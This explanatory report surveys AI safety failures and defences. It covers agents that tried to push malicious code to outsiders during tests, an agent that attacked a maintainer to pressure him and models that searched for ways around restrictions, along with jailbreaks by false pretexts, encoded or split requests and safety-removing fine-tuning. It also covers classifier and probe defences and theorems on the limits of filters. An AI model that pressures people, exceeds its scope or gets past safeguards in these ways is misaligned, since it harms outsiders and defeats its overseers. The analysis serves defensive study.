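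They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the incident was a one-off. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for the other runs, the main reason for not doing so, taken from the model's written reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
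| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than it looks, since the model held back mostly because an attack seemed difficult. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone further. Earlier tests had also revealed little about how Mythos 5 would behave in these tests. Before release, Anthropic had rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, which attempted delivery 52 percentage points less often. Opus 4.8 frequently ran out of room for text, so its true rate may be higher, but probably not by enough to close the gap.

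The newer Claude models did much better, but this may be because better training taught them to respect outsiders or because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so far more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on which explanation is right. AISI's caution seems right, because the comparison cannot separate the two. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is similarly hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

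Anthropic first responded publicly by calling for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely, as reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In its October assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of the test and had affected real people and organisations.

Agents have also misbehaved outside tests. Anthropic (2026) describes an incident in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure him into reversing the decision.

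OpenAI found related problems when its staff used a model built to work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models had usually given up when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI's existing tests had missed the behaviour. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, since agents can lose track of them. The company says this kept the model's behaviour aligned for longer.

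In addition to training, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work, because steps that look acceptable one by one can add up to something nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited internal access.

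### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly divide large tasks among several agents, each with its own role and conversation. Developers mostly train and test models one at a time, so working in a team is another unfamiliar situation, even if every agent would behave well alone.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model, using five Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of those 28, which would raise the average cost to at least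 $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager divided it among eight programmers, who could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

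More capable models did not always have a wider gap. On a second task, which asked for a news recommender that would attract many views while showing little misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of three points and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. On ten consulting assignments, some of them ethically dubious, Opus 4.1 had the clearest gap. A company therefore cannot predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

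The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Team agents were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix it once they knew. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. Once the analysis accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference fell to about four points and was no longer statistically significant. This explanation worked less well for the recommender, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

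If every agent stays within its assigned task, no agent checks the whole program. Developers often want agents to stay within their tasks, though, and an agent that rewrites other agents' work can cause problems too. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped in some cases. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, teams with this setup scored about 32 points higher than the ordinary team.

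The study's results depend on the researchers' assumption that the single agent's choice is the correct one. Because the goals conflict, a team that puts cost first has still followed part of its instructions. The assumption is easy to accept when a missed case of sepsis is fatal, but less obvious for a news recommender. All the models were Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

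The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, propose that users change how they organise teams of agents. They did not train models on teamwork, so it is unknown whether more training data would close this gap. For now, the company that assembles the agents has to assign responsibility for the whole system, because each agent's safety training does not reliably do so.

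## Why do false stories about the user's purpose get past safeguards?

A safeguard can fail even on a familiar, clearly worded request, because the words may not reveal what the user will do with the answer. A penetration tester, hired to break into a company's network and report its weak points, may type exactly what a criminal would. The model and its classifiers usually have only the conversation as evidence, and the user can claim any purpose in it.

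*Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (The Star, 2026) describes a test in which a team got a commercial language model to create a disinformation campaign about an Australian political party by calling the task a simulation. The model produced visuals, hashtags and posts tailored to particular platforms. Someone could use such posts in a real campaign.

According to GAO, one reason misuse in general is possible is that generative AI cannot easily tell harmless requests from malicious ones. A user's stated purpose is some evidence of intent, but it becomes weaker evidence as attackers learn what to claim. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with a penetration test, and ten of them are attackers. Of the 990 professionals, 891 mention that the client has authorised the test, but only one attacker thinks to say so. Then one of the 892 people who mention authorisation is an attacker,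 compared with nine of the 108 who don't. A developer could reasonably train a model to be more helpful to people who mention authorisation.

Now suppose nine of the ten attackers have learned to say they are authorised. Attackers then make up 1% of the people who say this and 1% of those who don't, so the claim doesn't help identify them. A model that learned to give weight to the claim will keep doing so until its developer retrains it. Training the model to ignore such claims would fix this, but it would then treat honest professionals as suspects.

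### Four categories of cybersecurity request

Cybersecurity is an especially hard case because defenders routinely do what attackers do. After redeploying Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories its classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
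| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, with some false alarms |

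Some of the prohibited activities are useful to defenders, but Anthropic blocks them because they are far more useful to attackers. This rule applies whatever the user's purpose, so lying about that purpose should not help.

Purpose matters most for high-risk dual use. According to Anthropic, legitimate and harmful requests in this category differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier cannot check either from the conversation, so Anthropic tries to block these requests from professionals and criminals alike. This is a reasonable answer to false pretexts, but it shuts out many honest users. Professionals at vetted organisations can get the less restricted Mythos models because Anthropic has checked who they are and does not have to rely on what they type.

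A pretext can still work by making high-risk work look like it belongs in a lower-risk category. The line between the categories is also hard to apply. For finding vulnerabilities, it depends on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw, which may change whenever a competitor releases a new model. It is also not always possible to know how well hidden the flaws are before searching for them.

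### The safety margin and its cost

The safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose, gives some protection against this kind of misjudgement. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for apparent danger, and harmful requests score at least 70 when the user asks plainly. If the developer blocks only requests that score 70 or more, and a good cover story lowers the score by 15 points, a harmful request that would have scored 75 scores 60 and gets through. Blocking everything from 50 upwards would stop it, but would also block all the harmless requests that score between 50 and 70.

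The numbers are invented, but Anthropic similarly argues that many jailbreaks are narrow and get a user only into the margin, where requests are unlikely to do harm. A stronger jailbreak could still get a user past the margin, to requests that are more likely to do harm.

Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* described the filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example. Anthropic has since adjusted its biology classifier and says it now triggers on many fewer harmless requests.

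Safeguards burden some users more than others. Anthropic's launch figure, that safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, is an average over all users, most of whom probably never ask about exploits or pathogens. A security engineer or a biologist, whose daily work is close to what the safeguards block, is likely to get far more refusals.

### Spies who posed as security testers

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets. The hackers told the model that it was working for a legitimate security firm and carrying out defensive tests. They also divided the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic said the hackers succeeded in a small number of cases.

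The story suited the task because an authorised test and a real intrusion can involve the same technical steps. The main difference is whether the network's owner has agreed, which Claude had no way to confirm from the conversation.

The Star reports that Anthropic discovered the campaign through separate tools that monitor activity on its systems, but this monitoring did not prevent every intrusion.

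Of the cases discussed here, this is the best evidence that criminals or spies actually use false pretexts, since the operators were real attackers with real targets. It is weaker evidence of how much the pretext mattered, because the hackers also split up the work, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether either tactic would have been enough alone. The account also comes from Anthropic, whose safeguards failed, although the company had little to gain from inventing the failure.

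### GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, GAO investigators tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that all four gave them information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes tests in which investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI, using individual accounts under invented identities. They chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm, and randomly assigned two chatbots to each. They started on free accounts and later paid for upgrades on three of the services to get higher usage limits. They planned to stop once a chatbot had given potentially feasible information, or after 24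 working hours without it.

The investigators first tried prewritten prompts from published work, including material from NIST, but none got past the safeguards of the four chatbots. They then adapted their follow-up messages to each chatbot's replies and got past the safeguards with what GAO calls common techniques. A test that used only the prewritten prompts would therefore have found no weakness in any of the four.

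Every chatbot's safeguards did trigger at some point, whether by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts. One company suspended the investigators' account after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. Suspending an account or deleting chats afterward does not stop a user who has already copied the answers.

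GAO then checked the information through research, site visits and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. It assessed whether a person could probably carry out a plan made with the information, not whether the attack would succeed. The investigators did not build a device and could not verify every step. The plans also contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that one plan had roads in the wrong place.

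GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but is concerned that the chatbots combined it into viable plans within hours rather than the weeks or months it would otherwise take. That could be a large advantage for an attacker with little expertise. The tests were not designed to measure this advantage. Measuring it would require comparing people who had a chatbot with similar people who had only a search engine.

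The results also cannot show which company has the best safeguards, because GAO labelled the chatbots A to D without revealing which was which and tried only one scenario on each. Four successes by persistent investigators do not establish how often members of the public would succeed.

Google replied that the tests had used earlier models and that it continued to improve them. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it worked to improve safety with each release, and OpenAI acknowledged that work remained. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings, but it did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, and it said it took that finding seriously.

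According to Brinsa, OpenAI wrote in its letter that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the tests and decided that three, or about 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. GAO nevertheless found the information from ChatGPT viable for planning an attack. Both findings can be true, because a few bad answers may be enough, or many acceptable answers may be dangerous when combined. A developer that grades each response separately could miss this second problem.

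Anthropic's letter is the main reason to put these tests in the false-pretext category. GAO sensibly withheld its techniques, and the invented identities prove only that the investigators lied about who they were. Their lies about purpose may have mattered most, but the hours of adaptive conversation may have mattered more, because such conversation can weaken safeguards without any lie.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

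The Fable 5 episode is a harder case because the two sides disagree about whether the request was a pretext. The Amazon researchers' report led to the export controls of June 12, 2026, which led to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day, describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the model found a few minor vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had reviewed, all previously known. Its fuller account of June 30 adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

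In a post quoted by Willison (2026), in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the security researcher Katie Moussouris says that the Amazon researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. When Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, the researchers asked it to repair the code instead. They then used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

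Moussouris does not call these scripts exploits, but Moussouris and Anthropic may be describing the same code, since one way to test a fix is to try the attack it should prevent. Anthropic's June 30 account is probably more reliable here, because the company had by then reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and the admission did not help its case.

Moussouris argues that nobody bypassed the safeguards. The prompts worked because they were requests for defensive work, and defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. Moussouris also argues that no developer could remove the model's ability to do this work without making it worse at repairing software. If that is right, Fable 5's mistake was its first refusal rather than its later help.

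Anthropic also objected to the order, saying that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It argued that recalling a widely used product over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases of frontier models if the same standard applied to every company. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, was more critical, pointing out how quickly someone had bypassed a restriction meant to prevent cyberattacks.

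The government's reasons are less well documented, but it had some cause for alarm. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) cites an unnamed official who said that a Mythos model had identified vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours during a test, but that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. Since only safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, an official could reasonably worry about a bypass even if its first results were trivial.

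Anthropic's main evidence that the danger was small is that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, matched Fable 5's results. Even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit demonstration. This is strong evidence that the output in the Amazon report gave attackers almost nothing new.

The comparison with weaker models is weaker evidence about the method. If the flaws were easy to find, weaker models would probably find them too, and the comparison would not show what Fable 5 might have found in harder code when asked the same way. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but to show that it could not have done so, someone would need to test it on flaws that the weaker models miss.

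The episode fits the false-pretext category only loosely, because the model did repair code and the stated purpose was therefore at least partly true. The researchers also changed their wording, which resembles disguised input, but the request was still readable and the new wording did not hide the code or the task. It presented the same code as something to repair instead of something to review for security. Repairing a security flaw requires finding it first, so the safeguards treated two overlapping tasks differently because of how the user described the goal.

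The extra false alarms from Anthropic's new classifier partly support Moussouris's warning that defensive work would suffer. The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on its severity scale for jailbreaks, so that companies and officials could agree on how serious a new jailbreak is.

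When the new classifier blocks a request, the request still goes to Opus 4.8, which had matched Fable 5's results in Anthropic's tests. So for the code in the Amazon report, the repair may have affected which model answers more than it affected what a user can obtain. The repair would matter more for well-hidden flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 cannot.

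## Why does disguising a request get past refusals and classifiers?

A disguise changes the form of a request, for example by encoding it or wording it oddly, whereas a cover story changes the reason the user gives for it. A disguise works when the model can still interpret the request but the safeguard can't.

Refusals are vulnerable because safety training covers only some of the codes, languages and writing styles that a model learns in pretraining.

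Disguise also gets past classifiers, but for other reasons. A classifier is usually less capable than the model it protects, so it may not be able to decode disguised text that the model can. It may also lack context. If a user's message sets up a code in which everyday words stand for dangerous chemicals, a classifier that checks only the reply will treat it as text about everyday things.

Checking both the request and the reply makes disguise harder. An output classifier can still catch a plain answer to an encoded question, so the attacker must get the model to disguise its answer too. The model then has to solve the problem and keep up the disguise at the same time, which makes it less accurate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Constitutional Classifiers++* using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right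 when asked normally, 49% under one attack that used disguise and 32.3% under another. Guessing among four options would get about 25%, so the second attack left the model little better than chance. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

### Which disguises have lasted

Most disguises fall into four types. Encodings put the text into a cipher or another notation. Unusual styles leave the text readable but change its wording, spelling or format. Machine-searched strings look like nonsense, and a program finds them by testing many variations until the model stops refusing. Split requests break a harmful question into harmless-looking parts, which the model puts back together.

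Encodings, unusual styles and machine-searched strings were all in use by 2023, when refusals were often the main obstacle. Machine-searched strings seem to have lost the most effectiveness since then, at least against products with output classifiers. The string disguises only the request, so the harmful answer usually appears in plain text, which the classifier can read. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of attack among the attacks that output classifiers counter.

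Encodings and changed wording have stayed effective for longer. Both were among the most successful strategies in a public challenge that Anthropic ran in February 2025. By early 2026, the company's researchers were most concerned about split requests and disguised replies, which attackers could combine.

This history comes mainly from one company's classifiers. Older disguises can still work where refusals are the only safeguard, as Cisco's 2026 results with paraphrased prompts suggest.

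### How Anthropic trains classifiers from written rules

Anthropic's main response to disguised requests is a method it calls Constitutional Classifiers. It starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might learn to block all chemistry.

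Anthropic then uses a model without refusal training to write requests for every category, along with replies to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. Software translates and rewords the examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same request in many forms. An automated attacker adds new jailbreaks, and contractors supply harmless questions. The method addresses the gap that disguises exploit, but only for disguises that the developer can think of or its software can generate.

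The 2025 system had two classifiers. The input classifier checked the request, and Anthropic also trained it to block attempts to set up a code for the reply. After each token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote, the output classifier updated its estimate of the chance that the complete reply would be harmful. The product stopped the reply if this score passed a threshold. Since the product could not undo a stop, training gradually shifted from scoring each point separately to using the highest score so far.

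### The tests in 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering rewards of up to $15,000 for jailbreaks. It invited 405 people, and about 183 of them took an active part over two months. They tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues put the testers' total effort at more than 3,000 hours, with a central estimate of 4,720.

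None of the 113 reports that testers submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports reached that level on more than six questions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site, far too much for a commercial product.

Anthropic traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a software error that let the reply continue for up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged it. Most of the other high-scoring reports relied on innocent-sounding rewording or on very long answers, which tended to include more of the details that the automatic grader scored. Sharma and colleagues conclude that testers had mostly exploited the grader, and that many of the answers were less useful than their scores implied. That is plausible for the long answers, but innocent-sounding rewording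 also disguises a request, so some of those successes were probably classifier failures as well.

The researchers then replayed a sample of the testers' prompts with different safeguards switched on. The success rate per prompt was about 16% for a model without safety training and 14% for one with it. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and then adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. Even the 16% rate was low, probably because testers had often changed the meaning of the questions to get them through. Safety training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the two classifiers stopped nearly all of the rest.

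A later version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it with 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques they had left out of the training data. Claude blocked 14% of them alone and more than 95% with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, though refusals rose more on chemistry questions. Running the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

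The 95% figure comes from a static test, whereas participants in the public challenge could adapt their attacks. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh days four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most successful strategies included encodings, substituted words, role play and instructions planted in the prompt.

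The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a real product it could have investigated suspicious accounts and retrained the classifiers. But a real attacker could keep going for months.

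Willison objected to the prototype test's focus on universal jailbreaks, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert making a weapon needs help with many steps. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on the most successful tester. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This argument works for a novice who needs help with everything, but Willison's objection holds for someone with training who is missing one piece of information.

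### The 2026 version

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the 2025 design, in which the input and output classifiers each lacked information the other had. Attackers could split up a harmful request to get it past the input classifier, and they could have the model disguise its reply to get it past the output classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply together with the request. A reply about food flavourings looks harmless on its own, but not alongside a message that makes "flavouring" a code word for a chemical. To save compute, they then added a first stage that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the main model's activations.

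The probe is particularly well suited to catching disguised requests. To reply usefully to one, the model has to work out what it means, which should leave traces in the model's activations even if the text looks innocent. Anthropic's research summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, says that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than the final output. But the probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so the final system combines its score with a classifier's before blocking anything.

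Paid testers attacked all four designs, using eight target questions. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of these questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
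| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe with second-stage classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Testers found four universal jailbreaks in the design with separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours of work. They found one in the exchange classifier after 100 hours, and none in the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

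These results favour the newer designs, but the counts are small. If testers had found vulnerabilities in the final system at the same rate as in the oldest design, they would have found three or four instead of one, and chance could account for that difference. Cunningham and colleagues also report in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A clean result from one group of testers therefore doesn't mean that no universal jailbreak exists.

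The improvement in false refusals also depends on the comparison. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%. But the older design in the table, with updated settings, flagged only 0.073% of real traffic, so the more comparable drop is about a third. The saving in compute is much larger, since the final system uses about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier.

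### False alarms and repeated attempts

Most requests are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate affects many people. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and block about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 blocked requests would be harmful.

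If the false-alarm rate were 0.05% and detection stayed at 95%, the classifier would wrongly block about 500 harmless requests, and roughly one blocked request in six would be harmful. A developer could then have people review a much larger share of the blocked requests. But most blocked requests would still be harmless, so a developer can't punish everyone whose request a classifier blocks.

These drawbacks can change a safeguard, as they did with the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched the model in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, including those in the safety margin. It judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it did not want to delay the release for everyone else while refining the classifier. As a result, people with ordinary questions about symptoms or lab results often got an answer from a less capable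 model.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. It then updated the training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the less capable model. Dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to that model, so professional researchers cannot rely on Fable 5 for much of their work.

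Anthropic says it checked that the revised classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement gives no detection rate, so the 85% figure measures only the benefit to users. Narrower rules don't necessarily let more harmful requests through, because a classifier can get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Confirming that would require testing the revised version against new attacks.

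A classifier's misses matter more when an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. To keep that chance below 10%, the classifier would have to catch about 99.5% of attempts.

The 64% figure is too high for a careless attacker, whose small changes to a bad disguise may all fail for the same reason. A skilled attacker learns from each block, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than the first. Repeated attempts also leave a record. At this detection rate, 20 attempts would produce 19 blocks on average, and a developer that monitors accounts can act on them.

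### A mathematical limit on filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no amount of training can produce a filter with no gaps for at least some models.

Their main theorem concerns a filter that checks prompts before they reach the model. The filter's designer can try out prompts on the model beforehand, but the filter has no access to the model's internals and runs much faster than the model. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, so that the filter cannot tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The filter would block both at nearly the same rate, so it could stop the harmful prompts only by blocking the harmless ones too.

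The proof uses time-lock puzzles. A time-lock puzzle is a message that its sender can lock quickly but that nobody else can open without a set amount of computation. The standard version requires the solver to compute

r^(2^t) mod n,

which is the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, a product of two secret prime numbers. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Anyone else is believed to need t squarings, one after another, and adding more computers does not help because each squaring needs the previous result. If the model has time for t squarings and the filter does not, only the model can open the message. Ball and colleagues proved that such a message can be hidden in a prompt that looks entirely ordinary.

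Other versions of the theorem cover stronger filters. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, no filter that runs in polynomial time (the usual standard for an efficient program, where running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) can detect the harmful prompts. This version assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A version without a shared secret assumes public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it.

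Output filters have a limit too. The theorem for them again relies on time-lock puzzles and holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. However, it applies only where harm is hard to recognise from the reply itself, so an output filter can still catch a reply that plainly contains weapon instructions.

The theorems prove only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof is contrived, since ordinary chatbots do not look for locked messages in their prompts and open them. They reply that cryptographers have often seen weaknesses that looked artificial turn into real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network. This is a good reason not to promise a perfect filter, but it gives no estimate of how often a real one will fail.

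The main theorem also depends on the filter being outside the model. A probe uses activations that the model has already computed, so it does not have to repeat the model's work with less computing power. The theorem does not rule out such filters, though Ball and colleagues did not prove that they work.

### Does the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis matter here?

The theorems would lose their support if their cryptographic assumptions were false. It became natural to ask whether this might be the case on October 26, 2026, when OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption about how hard certain problems are.

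The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part conditions can be true. It held that, for some constant c above zero, every method of solving 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn) in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm has a running time whose main factor is

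2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

The refutation does not undermine the limits on filters. None of the theorems assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The versions based on one-way functions and public-key encryption only need to hold against polynomial-time attackers, and the new algorithm takes far longer than polynomial time. Anyone who could factor n into its two primes could break the standard time-lock puzzle, but existing factoring methods are already much faster than the new algorithm's bound. Translating another problem into 3-SAT can also add so many variables that the speed-up disappears. Fortnow notes that this happens with Subset Sum and Traveling Salesman.

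The algorithm is no threat in practice either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of it will ever beat the standard method for solving such problems.

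*Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* set out conditions under which the Exponential Time Hypothesis would imply that one-way functions exist, which would have given cryptography a firmer basis. The refutation showed that the hypothesis is false, so this argument no longer works. One-way functions may still exist, and Ball and colleagues assume directly that they do.

Advances in quantum computing are more relevant, because a large enough quantum computer could break the standard time-lock puzzle. Ball and colleagues therefore point to newer puzzles based on a problem called Learning With Errors, which researchers hope will resist quantum attack. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) describes a quantum algorithm, discovered by AI, that solves two structured variants of this problem far faster than researchers had thought possible. The algorithm doesn't directly break the unstructured problem,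 and it would be impractical even on a quantum computer able to run it. EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) reports that no one has demonstrated a practical attack on deployed internet systems that use RSA, an encryption method based on the same kind of numbers as the standard puzzle.

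## How does further training remove a model's safety behaviour?

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on new data, changes the model itself, whereas an attacker who relies on a disguise or a false story can only send it messages. Companies fine-tune models for ordinary reasons. A law firm might fine-tune one on contracts to make it better at drafting them. But fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters that safety training adjusted earlier, and the usual procedure does nothing to preserve those earlier changes.

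### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune by uploading data to the company, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 categories that the companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harm. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

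Training on ten harmful requests with harmful answers raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with 100. The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so the models were not just repeating memorised answers. They had become more likely to answer harmful requests in general, although their developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to train them to refuse such requests.

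Another set of ten examples contained nothing harmful and only taught the models to be obedient. It raised the rates to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2.

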